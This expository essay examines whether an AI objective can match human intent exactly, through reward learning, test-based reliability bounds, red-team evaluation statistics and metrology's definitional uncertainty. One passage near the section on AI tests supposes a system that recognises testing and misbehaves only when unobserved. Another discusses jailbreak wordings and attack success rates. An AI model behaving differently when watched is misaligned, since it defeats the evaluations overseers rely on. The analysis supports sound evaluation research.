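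Comparisons also leave open whether the better of two options is any good. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), each chatbot answer has an average reward and a spread. Adding the same number to every average, or multiplying every average and spread by the same positive number, changes no predicted comparison. The paper's remedy is to also estimate how likely each answer is to clear two fixed bars. If rewards follow a bell curve, an answer with an 84% chance of clearing a bar at 0 and a 50% chance of clearing a bar at 1 must have an average of 1 and a spread of 1. These estimates are unnecessary for choosing the best answer, but they help a system decide whether that answer is good enough to give.

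### Moving to a new house

An ambiguity that is harmless in one house can become harmful in another. The vase breaks one time in ten, and its owner assigns a value of 1 if it survives and −2 if it breaks, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. A reward function that gives 0 if the vase survives and 7 if it breaks has the same average, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. If nothing later depends on the vase, both produce exactly the same behaviour in this house, including the same slips.

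The owner then moves to a house with wobblier shelves, where vacuuming breaks the vase half the time. Under her own reward function, vacuuming is now worth −0.5, so the robot should leave the shelf alone, but under the other reward function it is worth 3.5, so the robot will vacuum there. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the learner has seen only behaviour, the learned reward for an action may have any average value wherever the probabilities of that action's results change.

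Their proof relies on letting rewards depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself. This suits an owner who minds broken vases but not vacuuming. Comparisons work better than demonstrations here because she can watch a clip in which the vase breaks and one in which it survives, then say which she prefers. As in machine teaching, though, she may need clips from several houses, in case no vase can break in the original one.

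Economists often need answers about conditions that nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with too little variation to show much about what a lower tax would do. A team estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under the high tax and calculated that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most people better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. The calculation depends on the team having picked the right preferences from all those that fit buyers' behaviour under the high tax.

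### Values or mistakes?

All this assumes that the learner knows how the owner's choices depend on her values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all her biases and errors. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Here are two readings of an owner who keeps her rooms clean:

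- She wants clean rooms and chooses well.
- She wants dirty rooms and always makes the worst choice by her own standards.

Both readings predict every choice she will make, in every house, but a robot built to serve her would clean her rooms under the first reading and dirty them under the second. In symbols, let p(R) be the behaviour that a planner p produces from values R, and let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged.

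Nobody believes the second reading, but in other cases the alternative is less absurd. In one experiment, people offered more for goods, including chocolate and wine, after thinking about an unrelated high number. Psychologists call this anchoring and count it as a bias. However, the behaviour alone is also consistent with people enjoying chocolate more after seeing a high number.

Every reward function fits every possible behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a robot does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives the robot at least half of the greatest possible *regret*. A policy's regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy.

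Preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, does little to rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Adding a couple of minus signs turns a program for the sensible pair into one for the reversed pair, so the two are nearly the same length. Other absurd pairs also have short programs, including one in which the person is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do exactly what she does.

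They also argue that the sensible pair is longer than these, because it has to include details such as how strongly anchoring affects chocolate compared with wine, but this is a conjecture. NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, published its referees' reports. One referee complained that the assumption behind this step was strong and unjustified, though the authors' reply later persuaded this referee. The conjecture is still open to doubt, because if people really pursue something like goals, working out those goals and biases might be the shortest way to predict what they do, however long the program is.

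Whether or not the conjecture is true, the reversed pair is almost as short as the sensible one, so Occam's razor still can't rule it out. Scientists face such ties too, but can usually ignore them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that a physicist could use either general relativity or a rival theory that makes identical predictions. A robot's designers can't ignore the tie, because the robot will act on the reward function and not on the whole pair. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) also doubts that simplicity has any evident relevance to choosing a policy.

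### Adding assumptions and evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, because people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and a learner could have them too.

Quite weak assumptions rule out the reversed owner. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an online post that makes the same argument, suggests assuming only that people learn. If a small child is offered a cricket and a cupcake fifty times, and starts by eating the cricket and crying but ends by reliably eating the cupcake and smiling, the child probably prefers cupcakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also models a person who is still learning, whereas earlier methods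 assumed that people's policies stay fixed.

Values are also connected, so a learner can infer more of them from a few it already knows. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who doesn't want the flu and believes that vaccination helps prevent it. We can infer that she will value being vaccinated without having seen her at a clinic, but this assumes that she is reasonable about means and ends.

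Evidence other than behaviour has to be interpreted before it can help. The same post describes a machine that presses one button, and switches to another whenever an outsider presses a third button, X. We know its entire program, but pressing X could still be coercive brain surgery that overrides what the machine wants, a release from an unwelcome duty, or a change in which button it enjoys. Another commenter objected that a pen with a retractable tip has just as many values as this machine. That seems right about the machine, but somebody would also have to say which parts of a person's brain scan were values.

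What people say is also evidence, though a learner could treat it as just more behaviour, as we might treat a dishonest politician's speech. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", teach a learner enough to interpret psychology papers and novels as people do. In its pessimistic scenario, biases and values are too entangled for a few examples to separate them, and the learner goes wrong as soon as it leaves the labelled cases. Today's language models readily classify anchoring as a bias, which favours the optimistic scenario for familiar cases but is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, where people themselves disagree.

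In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. People give the future less weight when they act than when they say what they want, so a gap between the two may point to a bias. The comparison would reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but somebody still has to decide that approval is closer than action to what the person values.

### When the assumed model is wrong

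If every inference needs a model of how people choose, a wrong model can produce a wrong reward function however much data there is. Suppose the owner values an intact vase as much as three clean rooms, and presses the wrong button one time in ten, however much is at stake. She chooses between two clean rooms and none, and then between an intact vase and two clean rooms. The options differ by two rooms' worth of value in the first choice and by one in the second, but she slips equally often in both. A learner that expects more slips when the options are close will conclude that the two differences are equal, so that a vase is worth four rooms. Its robot will then refuse to break two vases to clean seven extra rooms, although the trade would have gained her one room's worth of value.

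Skalse and Abate expect nobody will ever build a model of human choice without errors like this, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models led to smaller ones. Being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. If the owner carries a vase across a wet floor because the dry route is locked, a learner that doesn't know about the lock may conclude that she doesn't mind the risk.

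*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents a more drastic result for ranking n items from random comparisons. If people depart at all from the assumed model, an adversary who controls the departures can make all but a fraction 4/n of the comparisons useless for deciding which of two neighbouring items is better. With 100 items, only the 4% of comparisons that involve either item remain useful. The others would help only indirectly even if the model were right, so losing them matters less than the percentage suggests. The result also assumes an adversary, whereas people's mistakes are not usually chosen to mislead.

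Some wrong models do no harm until the environment changes. The owner might compare two clips, one in which the robot goes from the hall to the kitchen and one in which it dusts the hall. If she adds up the reward earned within each clip, she prefers the second, which earns 0.5 while the first earns 0. If she judges by regret, meaning how far the robot fell short of the best it could have done, she prefers the first, because the robot gives up a plan worth 0.9 for one worth 0.5 when it dusts the hall.

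Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied both models in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The 2025 version of the paper cites a finding that if people judge by regret while the learner assumes that they add up rewards, the learned reward for each action is its shortfall from the best action. In the example, that is 0 for going to the kitchen, 0 for cleaning it and −0.4 for dusting the hall, so the robot goes and cleans the kitchen, as the owner wants.

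But suppose someone locks the kitchen door. The owner would now like the robot to dust the hall. The learned reward is still 0 for each attempt to enter the kitchen and −0.4 for dusting, so the robot keeps pushing at the door. This learned reward is a shaped version of the owner's, with Φ equal to the best value available from each state. Shaping stays harmless in a new environment only if the added amount depends on where the robot ends up, and here the learner tied it to the action instead.

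According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), the regret model is also better at identifying rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried changing people to fit the model. In separate experiments, they gave people privileged information, trained them, or changed the question. This can make a learner's assumption more accurate, but training people to answer by a particular rule could also hide a preference that doesn't follow it.

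### What the judge believes

Even a person who chooses perfectly may be wrong about what she is judging. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such approval based on what the judge believed she saw. If the learner knows she believed she saw a grasp, it can correctly infer from her approval that she likes grasping.

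They describe each piece of behaviour by its features, as in the driver's test for robots, but keep two lists. One contains the features that are actually present and the other those that the judge believes are present. Her rating is the sum of the believed features, each multiplied by how much she values it, while the true worth uses the actual features. One of their examples concerns a child called Alice, who rates four stories:

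| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 give two equations with two unknowns, which show that Alice values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict what she will think of any story. Without story 3, the value of scariness would be unknown unless the learner already knew how it related to the others, for example that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

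More generally, ambiguity remains exactly when some change to the judge's values would leave all her ratings the same but alter the true worth of something the system could do. One way to rule out such a change is to show her enough cases that the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the feature lists she believed she saw.

Lang and Forré show how this can fail with a person who rates computer code. One piece of code contains a security vulnerability that she doesn't notice, and none of the other pieces has one. Her ratings are then compatible with her assigning any value to vulnerabilities, so a learner might infer that she likes them. Adding one piece of code in which she notices a vulnerability solves the problem, even though she still misjudges the first piece. But this works only if the learner has some other way to detect the vulnerability she missed.

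It also needs to know which features the judge cares about and what she believes about each case. Nobody has such a complete model of a person, but Lang and Forré show that a *covering* model also gives the right answer if its own ambiguity disappears. A covering model can reproduce every combination of true worth and ratings that the exact model allows. They suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models, which may already represent many human concepts, but they have not tested this. To confirm that a model covers a judge's beliefs, somebody would already have to know a good deal about those beliefs.

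The learner may also be mistaken about what happened. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that has to estimate hidden parts of each situation, and derives two errors in the learned reward. One comes from having finitely many comparisons and shrinks as more are collected. The other comes from the learner's wrong estimates of what it cannot see. If the robot wrongly believes that the vase behind the sofa is intact, repeatedly asking the owner about the same clip won't correct that belief.

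## What a run of passed tests shows

The owner of the household robot can check its decisions without knowing its reward function or writing down her own. She picks situations at random from those the robot will meet, watches what it does, and counts a failure whenever it does something she didn't want. If it passes 300 of these tests in a row, it may still fail the next one, but she can put an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail.

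If the robot fails in a fraction p of situations, it passes n independent tests with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.049. A robot that fails one time in a hundred, or more often, would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to

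3/n

If n tests all pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 tests give a limit of 1% and 3,000 give 0.1%. Doctors use this *rule of three* to estimate the highest plausible risk of a complication that no patient has had yet. The limit stays above zero however many tests pass. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero.

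The 95% means that software with a failure rate above the limit would pass every test at most 5% of the time, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the limit. That chance also depends on how probable such a rate was before the tests.

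Limiting several kinds of mistake at once takes more tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which applies the bound to software that reads financial documents, suggests dividing the permitted 5% among the limits. With five limits, each gets 1%, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,600 clean cases instead of 2,995.

### What the limit assumes

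The tests must have the same mix of situations as real use, which engineers call the *operational profile*. Suppose the robot enters the cellar one day a year and always smashes a vase there. If the owner tests it on 300 randomly chosen days, she has a 44% chance of missing the cellar visit. Her limit of 1% would still be correct, because one day in 365 is less than that. But the limit applies to the average over the year, whereas the tolerance ε defined earlier had to hold from every state. The limit also treats all failures as equal, whether the robot scratches a skirting board or smashes an heirloom.

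She could test a specification in the same way, by drawing pairs of outcomes at random and checking that it ranks each pair as she does. If it agreed with her on all 300 pairs, she could put an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of disagreement for pairs drawn this way. But a robot that optimises the specification chooses which outcomes occur, and they may be nothing like the ones she drew at random.

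The tests must also be independent. In Salako and Zhao's model, λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ = p, the tests are independent. If λ = 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the chance of passing them all is 1 − p however many there are, and 300 tests provide no more evidence than one. Something like this could happen if the owner ran all 300 in the same room on the same afternoon.

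Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can matter. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is fairly sure that they are, but gives a 5% chance to failures and successes coming in clusters. They calculate the lowest confidence her beliefs allow in a failure rate below one in 10,000. As the software passes more tests, this confidence first rises, then falls towards zero. It falls because even software that meets the target, for example by failing once in 20,000 uses, should fail eventually. If it never does, the tests may have been too easy, or whoever marked them may have missed failures. In the researchers' preliminary results, the effect is much weaker if the assessor also gives some probability to the software having no faults.

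The *test oracle* is the person or system that judges whether each test passed. If the owner misses half of all failures at random, 300 clean tests support a limit on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 1%. If she always misses the same kind of failure, such as vases swept under the sofa, no number of tests will reveal it. If the oracle compares the robot's behaviour with a written specification, a clean record supports a limit only on how often the robot departs from that specification.

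Finally, the system must stay the same. If the manufacturer updates the robot's software after test 300, the record belongs to the old version.

### Ten billion hours

Some systems need a far lower limit than one failure in a thousand. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce a failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software is this reliable would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

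Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs are rarer, so each takes longer to find than the one before.

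The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would cover the expected wait for a failure. But flight-control software handles about ten inputs a second, so to meet the same reliability target it could fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. Software that makes this many decisions needs too many tests for the shortcut to work, and AI systems with many users also make a great many decisions.

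Butler and Finelli point out that software doesn't wear out. A program is either correct or incorrect, and its failures look random only because its inputs are unpredictable. This suggests asking directly how likely the program is to be correct.

### The probability of perfection

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, showed why the probability that a program has no faults can be more useful than its failure rate. If a manufacturer sells a million cars and each makes 300 trips a year for ten years, the cars make three billion trips in all. If a critical program fails on average once in a billion trips, there is a 5% chance that it never fails in any of the cars. But if there is a 90% chance that the program has no faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it never fails, no matter how many trips the cars make.

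*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) calls software perfect if it will never fail in a particular operating environment, however long it runs. The *probability of perfection* is the closest thing in statistics to a measure of exactness, but a robot whose b is slightly off can still count as perfect in a small enough house. Bertolino and Strigini add that perfect software must meet users' actual requirements, not only a formal specification. A high probability of perfection in this sense would cover both verification and validation.

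Let θ be the probability of perfection before any tests, and suppose that the software, if it is faulty, fails at a rate p. Perfect software is certain to pass n tests, and faulty software passes them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of perfection after n passed tests is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

For a tester who starts at θ = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Failure rate if faulty | After 300 passes | After 3,000 passes | After 30,000 passes |
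|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 57.4% | 95.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 95.3% |
| 1 in a million | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.7% |

Three thousand passed tests make it very likely that software is perfect if the only alternative is that it fails once in a thousand uses, but they barely change the probability of perfection if the alternative is one failure in a million. The tester can't choose between these alternatives because she doesn't know how often the software would fail if it were faulty.

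Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore ask her for less. Suppose she gives a 50% probability to the software being perfect and 5% to its failure rate being above one in 1,000. The other 45% covers rates between zero and one in 1,000, but she doesn't say how it is spread. In the worst case, it all lies so close to zero that no test could tell such software from perfect software. Even an infinite number of passed tests would then eliminate only the 5%, raising her probability of perfection to 0.5/0.95, or 52.6%.

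If an assessor could rule out every failure rate between zero and one in 1,000, then 10,000 passed tests would raise her probability that the software is perfect from 50% to 99.995%. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider it unreasonable to rule out all those rates, and explore a compromise in which the possible failure rates of faulty software follow a smooth curve with a single peak. In their worst case of that kind, 10,000 passes raise the probability of perfection to 84%, and 100,000 raise it to 98%. These figures depend on how the curve behaves at rates far too small for the tests to detect.

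### Predicting the next year

The owner may not need to know whether the specification is perfect if she can get a good prediction for the coming year. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to make a prediction that can err only by being too pessimistic. Their method is a form of *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor states only the beliefs she can defend and then makes the worst prediction consistent with them.

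Here she states only θ. If the software is faulty, let its failure rate be q. After a record of n passed tests, the probability that it also handles the next m uses is

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ)

A large q does little damage to this prediction, because software that failed often would almost certainly have failed a test already. A tiny q does little damage either, because the software would probably get through the next m uses. The worst value is somewhere in between, and the method assumes that value. The formula gives the following worst-case chances of no failure in future use:

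| Future use compared with testing | θ = 50% | θ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 97% | 99.6% |
| Equally long | 83% | 97% |
| Ten times as long | 60% | 93% |
| Without limit | 50% | 90% |

So if the owner thinks there is an even chance that her robot is perfect, and it has worked for a year without a failure, she can count on at least an 83% chance of another such year. The tests raise this minimum, although in the worst case they do not make her any more confident that the robot is perfect. They help only over periods comparable to the testing. Over a long enough future, the minimum falls back toward the 50% she started with.

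A single failure invalidates the prediction. Perfect software can't fail, so the probability that this software is perfect drops to zero. The assessor has assumed nothing about how often faulty software fails, so the worst case is now software that nearly always fails. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength, since engineers do withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails and investigate before using it again.

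*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to any number of failure-rate ranges, each with a probability stated by the assessor, and to test records that include failures. It gives a general solution for the worst-case prediction and compares the method with a common shortcut, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing. With this shortcut, a tester who wants about a 99% chance that the next 46 uses succeed needs 4,602 passed tests. If she keeps only the probabilities that the shortcut gives to three ranges (up to one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above), and assumes the worst within each, she needs 46,861. If one test fails, the totals become 9,229 and 52,320.

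The shortcut assumes that faulty software fails half the time. Strigini and Povyakalo had warned that this assumption, though it seems cautious, makes the shortcut optimistic as soon as testing starts, because a few passed tests rule out software that bad.

An assessor can use the extension to predict anything after a failure only if they had grounds beforehand for thinking that the software was very reliable even if it wasn't perfect. Otherwise, the worst-case prediction can stay at zero after any number of successes. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that claims of extremely high reliability depend strongly on the stated beliefs. They also treat uses as independent, and warn that small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

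### Where a belief in perfection can come from

Most of θ has to come from something other than tests. Bertolino and Strigini describe two situations in which a probability of perfection above 90% is plausible. In one, the program is extremely simple, such as a few lines that compare a sensor reading with a threshold, and people have checked it very thoroughly. In the other, the claim covers only certain kinds of failure, and a formal proof rules them out. They consider most well-known software, from word processors to telephone exchanges, too complex or too carelessly made to have more than a negligible chance of being free of defects.

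Even when a program is simple and has been proved correct, estimating θ requires a record of how similar programs have turned out. If engineers have proved 100 similar programs correct and five later turned out to do the wrong thing, θ for a new one should be about 95%. Bertolino and Strigini complained in 1998 that nobody was collecting such statistics. Strigini and Povyakalo add that the statistics would be uncertain, because a program that has run for years without trouble may contain a fault that nobody has triggered.

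The audit of CLEVER provides one such statistic for specifications, since about half of the references were faulty. θ = 0.5 would therefore be a reasonable starting point for the next specification written in the same way. A shorter, plainer specification read by more people might deserve a much higher θ, but nobody has counted how often such specifications are right.

A simple backup can also make a system more reliable. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and Rushby about two controllers, either of which can prevent an accident. Suppose a robot's main software fails to avoid a vase once in 1,000 times, and a simple bumper switch that cuts the power has a 99% chance of being perfect. The probability that the robot breaks a vase is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. The result assumes, conservatively, that an imperfect switch fails whenever the main software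 does. It also assumes that the main software's failures are independent of whether the switch is perfect.

Multiplying two controllers' failure rates would be a mistake, because a vase that one sensor misses in a dark corner may be hard for the other to detect too. If each controller has passed 3,000 tests of its own, multiplying their limits would suggest that both fail together at most once in a million times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a bound that holds however the failures coincide. Here that bound is one in 2,000, the same limit that 6,000 passed tests of the complete system would give.

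### Tests of AI systems

Machine learning removes much of the usual support for θ. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied self-driving cars, whose core software learns from data and which engineers can't yet prove correct. They suggest that prior confidence could come instead from simpler safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Without that confidence, showing that a car meets one possible target they mention, one fatality in 10¹⁰ miles, would take about 30 billion miles without a fatality by the rule of three. Waymo's cars had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads at the time. The cars also receive updates and move to new cities, so the miles don't all test the same system in the same environment. Retraining the core software can also weaken the case for an unchanged safety subsystem, because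 it changes which mistakes the subsystem has to catch.

Chatbots and AI agents have no stable operational profile either, and some of their users are trying to make them fail. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one wording in ten million. In ordinary use this would hardly ever happen, but once somebody finds the wording and posts it online, anyone can trigger the failure as often as they like. A failure rate from random tests doesn't measure how hard such a wording is to find.

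Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much safety tests can show about harmful answers. If a model answers none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, the result supports an upper limit of about 0.6% on its rate of harmful answers. The same result is much less informative about rarer harms. Suppose a developer thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. After a clean result on all 520 requests, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%.

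Using a better attack can provide more evidence than adding more prompts. If an attack would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to have the same effect in the comparison above. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however often it succeeds. These rates are illustrative, and a tester would have to learn the real ones from models she already knew to be safe or unsafe.

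Published reports of zero failures are often hard to use in such a calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits developers' reported results. One OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at a single task, and one Anthropic result counts tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts each. Neither figure is a number of independent tests. A reported "0%" without a count is even less informative, because two failures in 500 tests also round to 0%, and no failures in ten tests would leave an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate.

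An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested. If the robot breaks vases only when its owner is out, the tests she watches will all miss the failure, and her 3/n bound applies only to how the robot behaves while she is there. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives limits on what outside tests can reveal about a system whose behaviour depends on hidden context of this kind.

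### Passing every time

Recorded failures usually rule out perfection for today's language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem, and every model answered every question six times.

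The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right on 16 tries, four for each version. The average for those five models was 86%.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16 if every try were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

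The last column is the single-try figure raised to the 16th power. Both models did far better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four, so it nearly always answered a given question correctly every time or wrongly every time, and repeating a question adds little evidence. Other models were less predictable, and on average about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right. A few correct repeats don't rule out occasional failures, since six correct answers out of six still leave an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate for that question.

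The exam can't show how often the models fail in use, because its questions don't come from an operational profile. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong. They also had trouble with the oracle, even for questions this simple. At least three out of four people had solved the original question in each of 251 families. After an audit, the researchers discarded 115 of these families because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and versions that changed the task. Another AI model then graded the answers. A check of the answers it had marked wrong found that only about 3% might have been right, but this check couldn't reveal wrong answers that the grader had passed.

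The results for similar questions matter most for generalising from a passed test. For each of the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the question families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The 18 models were right 97% of the time on the other three versions.

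## Whether there is an exact objective to match

Every method so far treats the intent as definite, even when nobody can see it. The robot's owner penalises a broken vase by exactly 3 because the example stipulates it. A real owner has never written such a number down, and perhaps there isn't one. If there isn't, no specification can match her intent exactly, and more testing will not help.

Metrologists know this problem well, because many of the things people measure turn out not to have one exact value.

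### A disc that is not quite round

Suppose a steel disc is slightly oval, 100.00 mm across at its narrowest and 100.02 mm at its widest. Measured with a ruler, its diameter is 100 mm. But an engineer who wants the diameter to a thousandth of a millimetre has to define what she means by it. A micrometer, which grips the disc between two jaws, gives anything from 100.00 to 100.02 mm, depending on where it grips. The smallest ring that fits around the disc is 100.02 mm across, and the circle that best fits its edge is about 100.01 mm across. More precise instruments would not make these numbers agree, because each method measures something different.

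*A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) describes the same problem for drilled holes and traces it to an incomplete definition of "diameter". Metrologists call the result *definitional uncertainty*, the part of a measurement's uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand" (the quantity someone wants to measure). JCGM notes that this is the smallest uncertainty any measurement of that quantity can have in practice.

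The engineer can remove the spread of 0.02 mm by defining the diameter as that of the smallest ring that fits around the disc. But the steel disc grows by about 0.001 mm for each degree it warms, so the definition also needs a temperature. At the scale of atoms, the disc has no sharp edge for a ring to touch. Phillips and colleagues say that a complete definition would in principle need an infinite amount of information. In practice, engineers stop adding detail when the remaining ambiguity is too small to matter for the job.

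Consistent results don't prove that a quantity has a single value. A British 50p coin has seven curved sides and is about 27.3 mm wide in every direction, so a micrometer gives the same answer however the coin is turned. Someone using only a micrometer might never suspect that the coin's "diameter" is ambiguous. The largest circle that fits inside the coin is about 26.6 mm across, while the smallest that fits around it is about 28.0 mm.

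### The argument over true values

Metrologists disagree about whether something like the oval disc has a true diameter. The entry for *true quantity value* in JCGM's vocabulary records three positions. In the older view, every quantity has a single true value, which in practice nobody can know. In a newer view, a quantity has a set of true values, all consistent with its incomplete definition, and nobody can know this set either. Others do without true values and ask only whether measurements are compatible with one another. Under the entry, people may treat the true value as "essentially unique" if definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

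The disagreement became practical in 2023, when a new introduction to the standard guide on measurement defined uncertainty as the doubt that remains about the true value after measuring. Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, objected that this definition covers only quantities with one true value, while most quantities people measure in daily life have some definitional uncertainty. They would rather define uncertainty mathematically, by the spread of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the quantity. For a webinar in July 2025, JCGM put forward another version that dropped the word "true" as redundant but still referred to "the value".

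According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), about 450 people gave their opinion at the webinar. Two-thirds favoured the new definition, but half wanted more justification for it. The two working groups responsible could not agree, so the next edition of the vocabulary went to a vote with the old definition. In the draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, several other definitions are worded so that people with different views of true values can all use them.

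Engineers can measure discs together without settling whether a true diameter exists, because they agree on how to define a diameter for a given job and how to report the remaining spread.

Mari and Giordani, in *Modeling measurement*, suggest that we can keep the idea of a true value if we apply it to a model. To find the area of a sheet of paper, people treat the sheet as a rectangle and multiply its sides. The product is the true area of the rectangle, and the uncertainty is about how well the rectangle represents the sheet. In the same way, b = 3 could be exactly true of a model in which the owner cares only about clean rooms and whole vases, however well or badly that model represents her.

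### Fixing a value by decision

A few quantities have one exact, known value. Light in a vacuum travels at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second because metrologists define the metre so that it does. JCGM (2023) explains that the modern system of units rests on seven constants with values fixed in this way. A laboratory that gets a different figure for the speed of light has made a mistake with its metre or its second.

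Defining one value as exact moves the uncertainty elsewhere. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris, and physicists had to measure the Planck constant. The Planck constant now has an exact value by definition, so the cylinder's mass has to be measured.

The score in a computer game, like checkmate in chess, is exact because the rules define it. A system built to maximise the score therefore has an exactly defined objective. If its builders wanted it to play with skill, however, the remaining uncertainty is whether a high score requires skill.

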